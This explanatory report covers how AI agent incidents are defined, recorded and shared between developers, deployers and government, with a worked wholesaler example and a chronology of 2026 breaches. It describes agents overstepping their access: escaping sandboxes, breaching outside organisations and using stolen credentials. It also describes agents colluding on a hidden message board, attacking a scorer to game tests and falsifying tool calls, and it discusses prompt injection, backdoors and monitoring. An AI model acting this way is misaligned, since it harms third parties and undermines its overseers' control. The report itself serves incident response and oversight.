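# Sharing information on AI agent risks between government and industry: incident reports and adversarial test results

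## Why information about agent failures has to move between companies and government

Information sharing on AI agent risks is the exchange of knowledge about how AI agents fail among the companies that build, test and use them, the organisations they harm, and government agencies. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act by itself towards a set goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can send an email, run a program or make a payment. When an agent goes wrong, it leaves traces in several organisations' computers, and usually no single organisation can see the whole event.

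### An agent and the software around it

In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's language model reads an invoice and writes the next step as text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into an action and passes the result back to the model, and this repeats until the job ends. The agent acts through tools, in this case a mailbox, an accounting system and a bank's payment page. It needs permission to use each tool, usually through a password or an access token, which determines what it may do there. One night the agent's login to the accounting system expires. The agent searches a shared folder, finds a password that a bookkeeper saved there, logs in under her name and pays the invoices. It pays the right amounts, but nobody told it to use her password, and no outsider tricked it into doing so.

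Before deployment, developers and outside evaluators test agents in sandboxes, which are computers set apart from real systems so that mistakes do no harm. This separation sometimes fails. In 2026, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

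### Who holds which part of the picture

The next morning, the wholesaler's records show only that the bookkeeper's account paid forty invoices at three o'clock, which looks like the work of a thief with a stolen password. The explanation is in the transcript of the agent's steps, which the vendor holds if the wholesaler rents the agent. The TechRadar piece reports that records are also split this way in real deployments. The vendor keeps the agent's trajectory (the sequence of its steps), while the customer keeps the audit logs of its cloud services, data platforms and login systems.

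The developer usually holds the most evidence. In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary "Key Practices" for handling agent incidents during training and evaluation. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want companies to preserve records including the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its reasoning traces, and the tool calls that the controls rejected. An evaluator holds the design of the test, including the instructions, the machines the agent could reach, and the safeguards that were switched off. The deployer, here the wholesaler, should know the agent's permissions. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, advises organisations to catalogue their service accounts, API keys (passwords for programs) and data flows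 before an incident.

An affected organisation may have no connection with the agent, but it has its own logs. These have one advantage over a transcript, because the system that received the agent's actions wrote them and the agent normally played no part in writing them.

Government can add threat intelligence, some of it classified, and the ability to compare models from different firms. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that federal testers had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. A tester who has worked on several rivals' models can check whether a behaviour is specific to one product or common to a whole generation of them, which no developer can determine from its own transcripts.

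Investigators often cannot fill these gaps afterwards. An AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so rerunning it may not reproduce the failure as it would with ordinary software. This makes the original records more important. Participants raised this problem at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists companies that may control the missing records, including model providers, resellers, cloud providers and managed service companies. The participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to keep evidence.

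Better contracts would not help an organisation that never signed one. By a security executive's count in the TechRadar piece, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. The executive's company sells security, but even if the share were much lower, some bystanders would still depend on someone else to tell them. Either the developer has to find the right person to call or a public body has to pass the warning on, which is the plainest argument for a government role.

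Other companies need the information too, but their engineers can learn little from current documentation of AI incidents about how to prevent a repeat. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), found that this documentation relies on second-hand accounts and lacks descriptive detail about the systems involved.

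### The agencies and the change from "AI" to "SI"

The Key Practices direct companies to three federal bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and public bodies defend their networks and receives reports of cyber incidents. CAISSI, a centre inside NIST, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements and is industry's main point of contact for such work, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Super Intelligence Security Center is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. NSA (2026) addresses the guidance especially to defenders of AI systems, military networks and defence contractors.

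How well the government can see across firms depends on its staff. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

The phrase "super intelligence" in these names comes from an executive order of autumn 2026, in which President Trump directed the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order covers non-statutory documents, and its effect on laws and existing agency names is uncertain, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. CAISSI has nevertheless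 changed its name, recently, from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agencies now use "SI" for the technology in general, including today's agents, whereas researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Anyone searching federal documents needs both terms, because NIST's workshop in May was about "AI Incident Management" and its report on the same workshop is about "SI Incident Management".

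### Sharing, reporting and response

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of the most advanced models. He warned the NIST workshop that people often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, which risks creating mechanisms that don't suit their purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for his talk, distinguishes the three terms as follows.

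| | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous | Two-way or many-way | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After an incident, within a set period | One-way, typically from industry to an authority | Regulators, oversight bodies |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, from the moment of identification | Two-way or many-way | Internal teams, affected parties |

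In the wholesaler's case, response means cutting off the agent's access that morning and asking the vendor to check similar agents. Reporting means formally notifying an authority, if a law or voluntary scheme covers the event. Sharing may come weeks later, when the vendor tells other developers that an agent with an expired login searched for someone else's login, and they test their own agents for the same behavior.

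Mixing information sharing with mandatory reporting causes practical problems. The Frontier Model Forum cautions against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations. A company will warn its competitors less if it fears that doing so will start a legal deadline for reporting. The Forum also objects to reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It has an interest in these questions, since reporting duties would fall on the companies that support it.

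Others want companies to report quickly. Under the scheme in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a provider would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The agency would then have the power to obtain information for an investigation and to demand stronger security from other providers. A finished analysis would arrive too late to guide that response. A law that asked for a short early notice and accepted the full account later would settle much of the disagreement over deadlines, though the Forum's worry about premature conclusions would still apply to the early notice.

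A report is also useful only if someone can act on it, and the Forum warns against treating reporting mandates as a substitute for response capability. Existing US doctrine divides the response to a cyber incident into four lines of effort, which CISA (2024) lists in a draft of the national response plan: asset response, threat response, intelligence support and the affected organisation's own response. Threat response ordinarily means pursuing whoever is behind an attack. When a company's own agent caused the damage, there may be no such person, and investigators have to examine a model and its harness instead. Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If they are right, a warning before the failure is more useful than a quick report after it.

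### Three kinds of content

The knowledge that companies and agencies might exchange falls into three kinds: unintended behaviour, deployment problems with their mitigations, and adversarial test results.

**Unintended behaviour** is anything the agent did that nobody asked for, such as borrowing the bookkeeper's password. The agencies call the serious cases "control incidents". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed a broader division for NIST's work, between incidents where AI is the object of an attack and incidents where AI is the subject, because its use or malfunction caused the harm. If one of the invoices had contained a hidden sentence telling the agent to look for a password, that would have been prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent will read. The agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it would not count as a control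 incident. The wholesaler's logs could look identical with or without the hidden sentence, and an investigator would need the transcript to tell the difference. Even classifying an event correctly can therefore require records from more than one company.

Another developer that receives a report of the behaviour can search its own transcripts for the same pattern, write a test for it and adjust training. A deployer can watch for the warning signs, in this case a failed login followed by a search through folders. The affected party learns which accounts to lock and whether it is dealing with a criminal. An agency can compare the report with others to see whether the behaviour is spreading across products.

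**Deployment problems** lie in the set-up around the model. The wholesaler left passwords in a shared folder and gave the agent access to it. A report of such a problem can include the remedy, which often works whatever the model. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several remedies from the Key Practices: giving an agent access only to what its task requires, using infrastructure once and discarding it, confining network traffic to an approved list of destinations, and placing "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes outside its bounds.

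Other deployers can copy such a fix without knowing the model's internals. Developers can ship safer default settings, and CISA can put the lesson into general advice. An affected organisation can ask whether the weakness that let the agent through has been fixed. Deployers also see things that developers miss. The TechRadar piece criticises the monitoring layers in the Key Practices (model, harness, host and network) for leaving out identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. In the wholesaler's case, the trouble showed up in the identity layer.

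**Adversarial test results** come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. In-Q-Tel (2026) calls red-teaming a time-bound evaluation of risk. Results can become outdated because a later model or a changed harness may behave differently. The developer can use a result to repair the weakness, and other developers can try the same attack on their own systems. A deployer can withhold a permission until the repair is available, and a potential victim can fix the kind of weakness the test exposed. Government evaluators can judge whether a capability threatens national security.

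Test results are the most awkward of the three to share because attackers can also use a working attack. CISA has a method for sharing results from tests of conventional cyber defences. According to ExecutiveGov, it gave two organisations detailed reports on their own red-team tests, then published the lessons in August 2026 without naming either organisation.

### Useful details are also the risky ones

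The wholesaler's vendor could safely publish that "an agent used a credential outside its permissions", but nobody could do much with that sentence. To look for the same failure, another developer would want the model version, the instructions, the error message at the expired login and each step from there to the bookkeeper's account. Those details may reveal whose product it was and perhaps which customer was using it. The transcript will also contain the invoices, with names and bank details. According to MeriTalk, the workshop also found that investigators need prompts, outputs and records of tool use, which may contain sensitive information.

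More detailed reports also carry more legal risk. The National Law Review article, by a practising lawyer, predicts that the Key Practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new official definitions will shape which documents opponents can demand in litigation. It adds that the agencies did not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A frank account of what went wrong could therefore become evidence against the company that wrote it. Competitors may also learn from it how the harness works and where the product is weak. The Future Society (2026), in its report on a roundtable about serious AI incidents, lists the difficulty of creating effective incentives for disclosure among its main findings.

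Different recipients need different details, so some details can be withheld from each. An affected company needs dates and account names but has little use for the model's weights. Another developer needs the sequence of steps but not the wholesaler's name. It is harder to withhold details from an agency that compares incidents across firms, because the agency can't determine whether two reports concern the same model if every identifying detail has been removed.

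## What happened to information about the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI developers often took weeks or months to disclose their agents' unauthorised actions, CNA reported in November. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, received a warning 83 days after an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered a break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

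### The cases

The Hugging Face incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Hundreds of agents escaped the closed test environment and got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service, where they obtained credentials and copied private code. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the Australian insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its requests. The government said the portal held aggregate figures on healthcare use and no patient histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

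Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more cases that became public in October. In one, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In the other case, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

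Much less is public about the cases at Google and Meta, which involved Irregular, a company that runs security tests on AI models. Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, according to the TechRadar opinion piece by the Mitiga executive. NPR reported on 8 August that a Meta model had breached an outside firm during a security test.

### When each party found out

Figures in brackets are days since the agent first acted against the outside organisation. The Medicare dates follow Australian time.

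| Case | Agent acted | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9), after finding the breach itself | By Hugging Face: on or before 16 July (5 at most). By OpenAI: unknown | By Hugging Face: 16 July (5). By OpenAI: 21 July (10) |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | Same notice | 24 September (97) |
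| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July (91–120 for the earliest) |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Unknown | Date unknown | Same notice | October (at least 123 for the earliest) |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September (72) | Early October (at least 75) | Same notice | October (at least 75) |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About September (roughly 120) |
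| Outside firm (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 8 August |

Press reports usually put the Medicare delay at 84 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, for example, counts from 18 June to 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more precise chronology, based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got in between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, which was 9 September in the United States. The delay was 83 days on either calendar, and the count of 84 comes from starting on an American date and finishing on an Australian one.

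According to the Mitiga executive, Anthropic says it took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip. Counting from 18 July gives 28 September, which fits Hoefer's statement that Anthropic detected the tip in late September. The police heard about it in early October, at least 75 days after 18 July.

### Nobody was watching

Most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. This period made up 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case and nearly the whole delay in Philadelphia. OpenAI had records of what its agent did in June, but found the breach only in a later review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age). People cannot read that many transcripts. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor agents under test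 (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

OpenAI already had such a monitor, an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do in its products, but had not applied it to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards, the company ran the reviewer on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI already knew these transcripts were bad, so the exercise can't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise across billions of ordinary runs. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have avoided part of the delay with tools it already had.

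The Australian government also missed the intrusion. Jose and Thomas report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Organisations that miss an intrusion may also lose the evidence of it, because companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive. If Services Australia followed that practice, its logs from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, one week after OpenAI's email.

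### Alerts that stayed inside the company

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of evaluation that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software packages.

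This time OpenAI took the server offline and restricted what agents could do with its replacement. On 6 July it reported the software flaw to JFrog, which makes the package software. It resumed the evaluations the next day, and on 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face. According to the technical report, the agents' message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same events as several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

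JFrog received a useful report within a day because the finding looked like an ordinary software flaw, which the security industry has long been used to disclosing. The agents' behaviour was harder to categorise. OpenAI concludes that such behaviour does not always fall neatly under safety or security, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a run.

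Hugging Face might have wanted to hear about some of this earlier. In May, agents in unrelated training work used access tokens that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July attack, but with a warning, Hugging Face would have known that agents were using leaked tokens on its platform, two months before other agents did so to much greater effect.

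### OpenAI knew, but Australia did not

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later. The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken accusation wastes the recipient's time, but a month is harder to justify. Services Australia's staff began validating the weakness on 14 September and confirmed it the next day, so a short provisional notice in August would have let them start fixing it while OpenAI continued its inquiries. In July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the company's credentials among its agents' files.

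The email contained much of what a defender needs. In it, OpenAI described in general terms what the model had done, said it had found no sign of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there read it for almost 36 hours, until a daily check on the Friday afternoon. The agency's security staff began work after the weekend. TechRadar reported that they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency, on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

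Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. His complaint about the mailbox is fair, but OpenAI isn't to blame for the days the message then spent inside the government. The tabled messages show that by then staff were also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the visa forms, but he does not say when. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic told the police about the false tip within days of detecting it. The police criticised the delay in detecting and reporting it, and that same month the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Immediate disclosure would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because Anthropic was unaware of the false tip for 72 days.

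### Hugging Face found the attack first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous agent system carried out the entire attack, and that the company did not know which model powered it. Hugging Face had already reported the incident to law enforcement, which makes the victim's report the earliest documented notice to any government.

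The victim also struggled to investigate. The commercial AI models it tried refused to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's attack data from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run, and completed the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days. Smaller organisations may lack the hardware or staff to do this, and would depend more on the developer's account.

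On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while following up an unrelated alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face again, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

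The companies could tell that they were investigating the same event only by comparing these records. OpenAI could see what its agents had collected but had not noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face had seen the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. The technical report does not give the date when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If Hugging Face had noticed it by 17 July, the two companies could have identified the attacker during their first conversation.

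Other organisations waited longer to be notified. In updates to its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Agents had begun using one outside account on 9 July, and OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July. CNA says that some of the later incidents at AI companies became known only because independent researchers discovered them, but it does not say which incidents.

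### What the reports on Hugging Face disclosed

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a separate investigation. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the chronology of missed alerts, the other organisations affected, and a plan to prevent a repeat. Some of its findings could help other developers directly. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) highlights the finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. OpenAI also found, in a test built after the incident, that models could become over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT.

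Forlini also lists what the report leaves out, including all code and the exact prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published on 29 July, is slightly shorter but includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. A defender looking for traces of a similar attack would probably learn more from Hugging Face's post-mortem.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) supplied some of the missing information about the prompt. It reports that the prompt told each agent to use one specified weakness in the target program and warned that any other approach would fail, so the agents had not misread a vague request. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, and they looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than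 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The investigators also corrected the public explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI's first announcement said that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in its July coverage of Hugging Face's post-mortem. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This matters to other developers because keeping the answers secret would not have removed that motive.

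### How much the investigators could see

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons through its task.

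OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, the team received a much larger set, covering agents that had used the message board whether or not they showed such signs. The investigators say they substantially expanded and revised their report as a result. If they had published after two days, their report would have been based on a small sample chosen by the company they were investigating.

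The investigators also could not question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and they had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. The investigators state that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked removal concerns how the research model was trained and used.

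The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the influence of the test. They did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own inquiry. Nearly all the data was from 7 July or later, so OpenAI's own report is the main account of why the alerts of 27 June and 5 July did not prevent the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

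Some facts remained uncertain even on the agreed questions. The investigators believe they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They found no case of an agent successfully deleting messages there, but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small experiments.

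Because there was so much material, the team also had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The team saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. A model from a different developer would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, though other models make similar errors of judgment.

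Critics quoted by Johnson say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small circle of little-known research groups, and ask why they do not use established incident response firms. In this case OpenAI used both, since CrowdStrike, a large security company, helped check its findings. The narrow scope seems a bigger weakness than the choice of investigator. METR has itself called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

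### How many incidents there were

Estimates of the total vary widely. The Mitiga executive who counted roughly 30 disclosed cases thinks the true number is probably over 80. He bases that figure on his own tally of company reports and "documented instances", but he doesn't list the cases or explain how he separates one from another. The method makes a large difference because the Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, five if each of the four additional accounts counts separately, or several hundred if each participating agent does.

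Johnson reports that many researchers at the AI companies think the number of similar escapes over the summer may have been much higher, in the hundreds or even thousands. This is a guess about events that nobody has detected or disclosed.

The number of disclosed incidents also depends on how thoroughly developers search their old records. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and mentioned a few accounts that agents had accessed in other evaluations. Within about two weeks it had documented the Medicare breach, and in September it disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour, according to ITPro. The Medicare breach happened before the Hugging Face attack but became public two months after it, so a list ordered by disclosure date would mislead readers about whether agents were getting worse.

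## What a report on an agent incident contains

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA officially defined agent failures on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The definition influences which events a company will think to report, and the practices describe the records that should support a report.

### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise limits set by the operator. The limits can be policies, controls or security measures, and they can be unwritten as long as they define the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. The event may occur during development, testing or use, and it counts even if nobody is harmed. For example, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox has caused a control incident even if it touches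 nothing outside.

A near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

The agencies contrast a control incident with a cybersecurity incident, which under federal law covers events that endanger information or information systems without lawful authority. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its data, while a control incident originates from an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both, but one that moves a factory machine without permission may cause only a control incident. The two can be hard to tell apart, because the legal definition also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies, and an agent that emails a stranger may well break one of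 those.

Most other official definitions require harm. The OECD, for example, counts an event as an AI incident if it leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that policy-oriented definitions mostly depend on harm that has already happened. Under such a definition, a company could leave out an agent's escape from a test environment if the escape did no damage, although other developers would want to know about it.

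### Four cases

In a **prompt injection**, such as the hidden sentence in the wholesaler's invoice, the agencies count any action the injected text requested as instructed. They write that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which seems to leave room for mixed events. For example, if an agent obeyed a hidden order to forward an inbox and then deleted its own log without being asked, the deletion would be uninstructed.

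A model with a backdoor might approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. The agencies treat the approval as instructed if someone trained the model to do this intentionally, even though the operator never sees a command, and as uninstructed if the behaviour arose by accident in training. The deployer sees the same behaviour in both cases, and only someone with access to the training data and its history has much chance of telling them apart.

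Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. Some files are locked, so the agent changes the folder's access settings and continues. Nobody told it not to, but that limit was implicit in the request, so the agent has left its task scope and the event fits the definition well. It is less clear whether the event is "significant", a word the agencies do not define. One company might report the changed settings while another dismisses them as a nuisance.

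The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, but whether a particular payment is a control incident depends on its cause. If the wholesaler's agent exceeds its payment limit to finish a job, that is a control incident. If the agent paid because of hidden text in an invoice, it is an attack. If the bookkeeper told the agent to pay everything overdue and one invoice was a duplicate, the agent did what the operator asked.

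### The records behind a report

According to National Law Review, the agencies ask operators to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs sufficient to reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning. They also ask for sandbox and network logs, copies of the environments, the model's weights and its intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

Time stamps allow two organisations to match their records. If an agent's log and a victim's server log both show the same request at 14:09, the two organisations are looking at the same event. The order of events also helps to separate causes from consequences. The logs need protection because agents have weakened their own monitors, according to the opinion piece in TechRadar.

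Tool calls show what the agent did and, if they were rejected, what it tried to do. Rejected calls are therefore some of the best evidence of a near-miss. One may be a slip, but twenty rejected calls by different routes suggest that the agent was looking for a way around the control.

Reasoning traces can help explain why the agent acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping software checks. The paper also cites evidence that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced an action, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A recipient should therefore compare the trace with the tool calls before accepting its explanation.

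A preserved environment shows what the agent could reach and whether a barrier was flawed. A developer can repeat a test on checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared. Saved weights keep the exact model available after the public product has changed.

The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and models from a different family to cross-check them. They also want operators to check similar agents for the same failure. If a company has checked similar agents, the report's recipient can tell whether the failure was limited to one run or is part of a wider problem.

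Many deployers have few of these records. Saul says that Amazon's cloud customers lack prompt logs, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions, among other things, and warns: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries an agent sends to document stores.

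Developers also delete data. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a customer's agent failure went unnoticed for 54 days, as the Medicare breach did, the 30-day default period would already have ended.

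### Why a rerun may not repeat the failure

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring likelier ones. The chosen fragment becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different word early on can make two runs of the same task diverge. The web pages and accounts that the agent uses may also have changed since the incident.

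Ezell and colleagues want reports to include the exact model version, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choices are) and the random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random picks). These details make a close reconstruction of the incident more likely. Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) lists low reproducibility among the obstacles to finding a root cause, along with the opacity of models and their dependence on outside services.

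A report that an incident could not be reproduced means little unless it gives the number of attempts. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, independently each time. An investigator who repeats the task ten times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The operator can avoid part of this problem by replaying the incident, which means feeding the recorded steps to the repaired monitor and checking whether it raises an alarm. The model doesn't have to misbehave again. The agencies suggest replay to check that stronger controls would have caught the incident. Replay can't show whether the model would still attempt the same thing.

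### Finding the cause and recording the recovery

According to National Law Review, voluntary reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, and not only on which systems were compromised. Ezell and colleagues offer a method for finding that explanation, which they adapted from the investigation of human error in fields such as aviation. They look for causes in three places:

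- **System factors** are part of the agent wherever it runs: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its standing instructions from the developer, and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as a vague task, a broken tool, excessive access or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice information, understand it, choose a course of action or carry it out. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

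An incident usually has more than one kind of cause, and different people can fix them. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw known as EchoLeak let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. The developer could filter incoming text better, and a customer could limit which messages the assistant reads. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's requests, or told the two apart and followed the commands anyway. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and an investigator would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to choose between them.

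Even a developer with full access may not find a single cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. A report should allow a cause to be marked as suspected or unknown.

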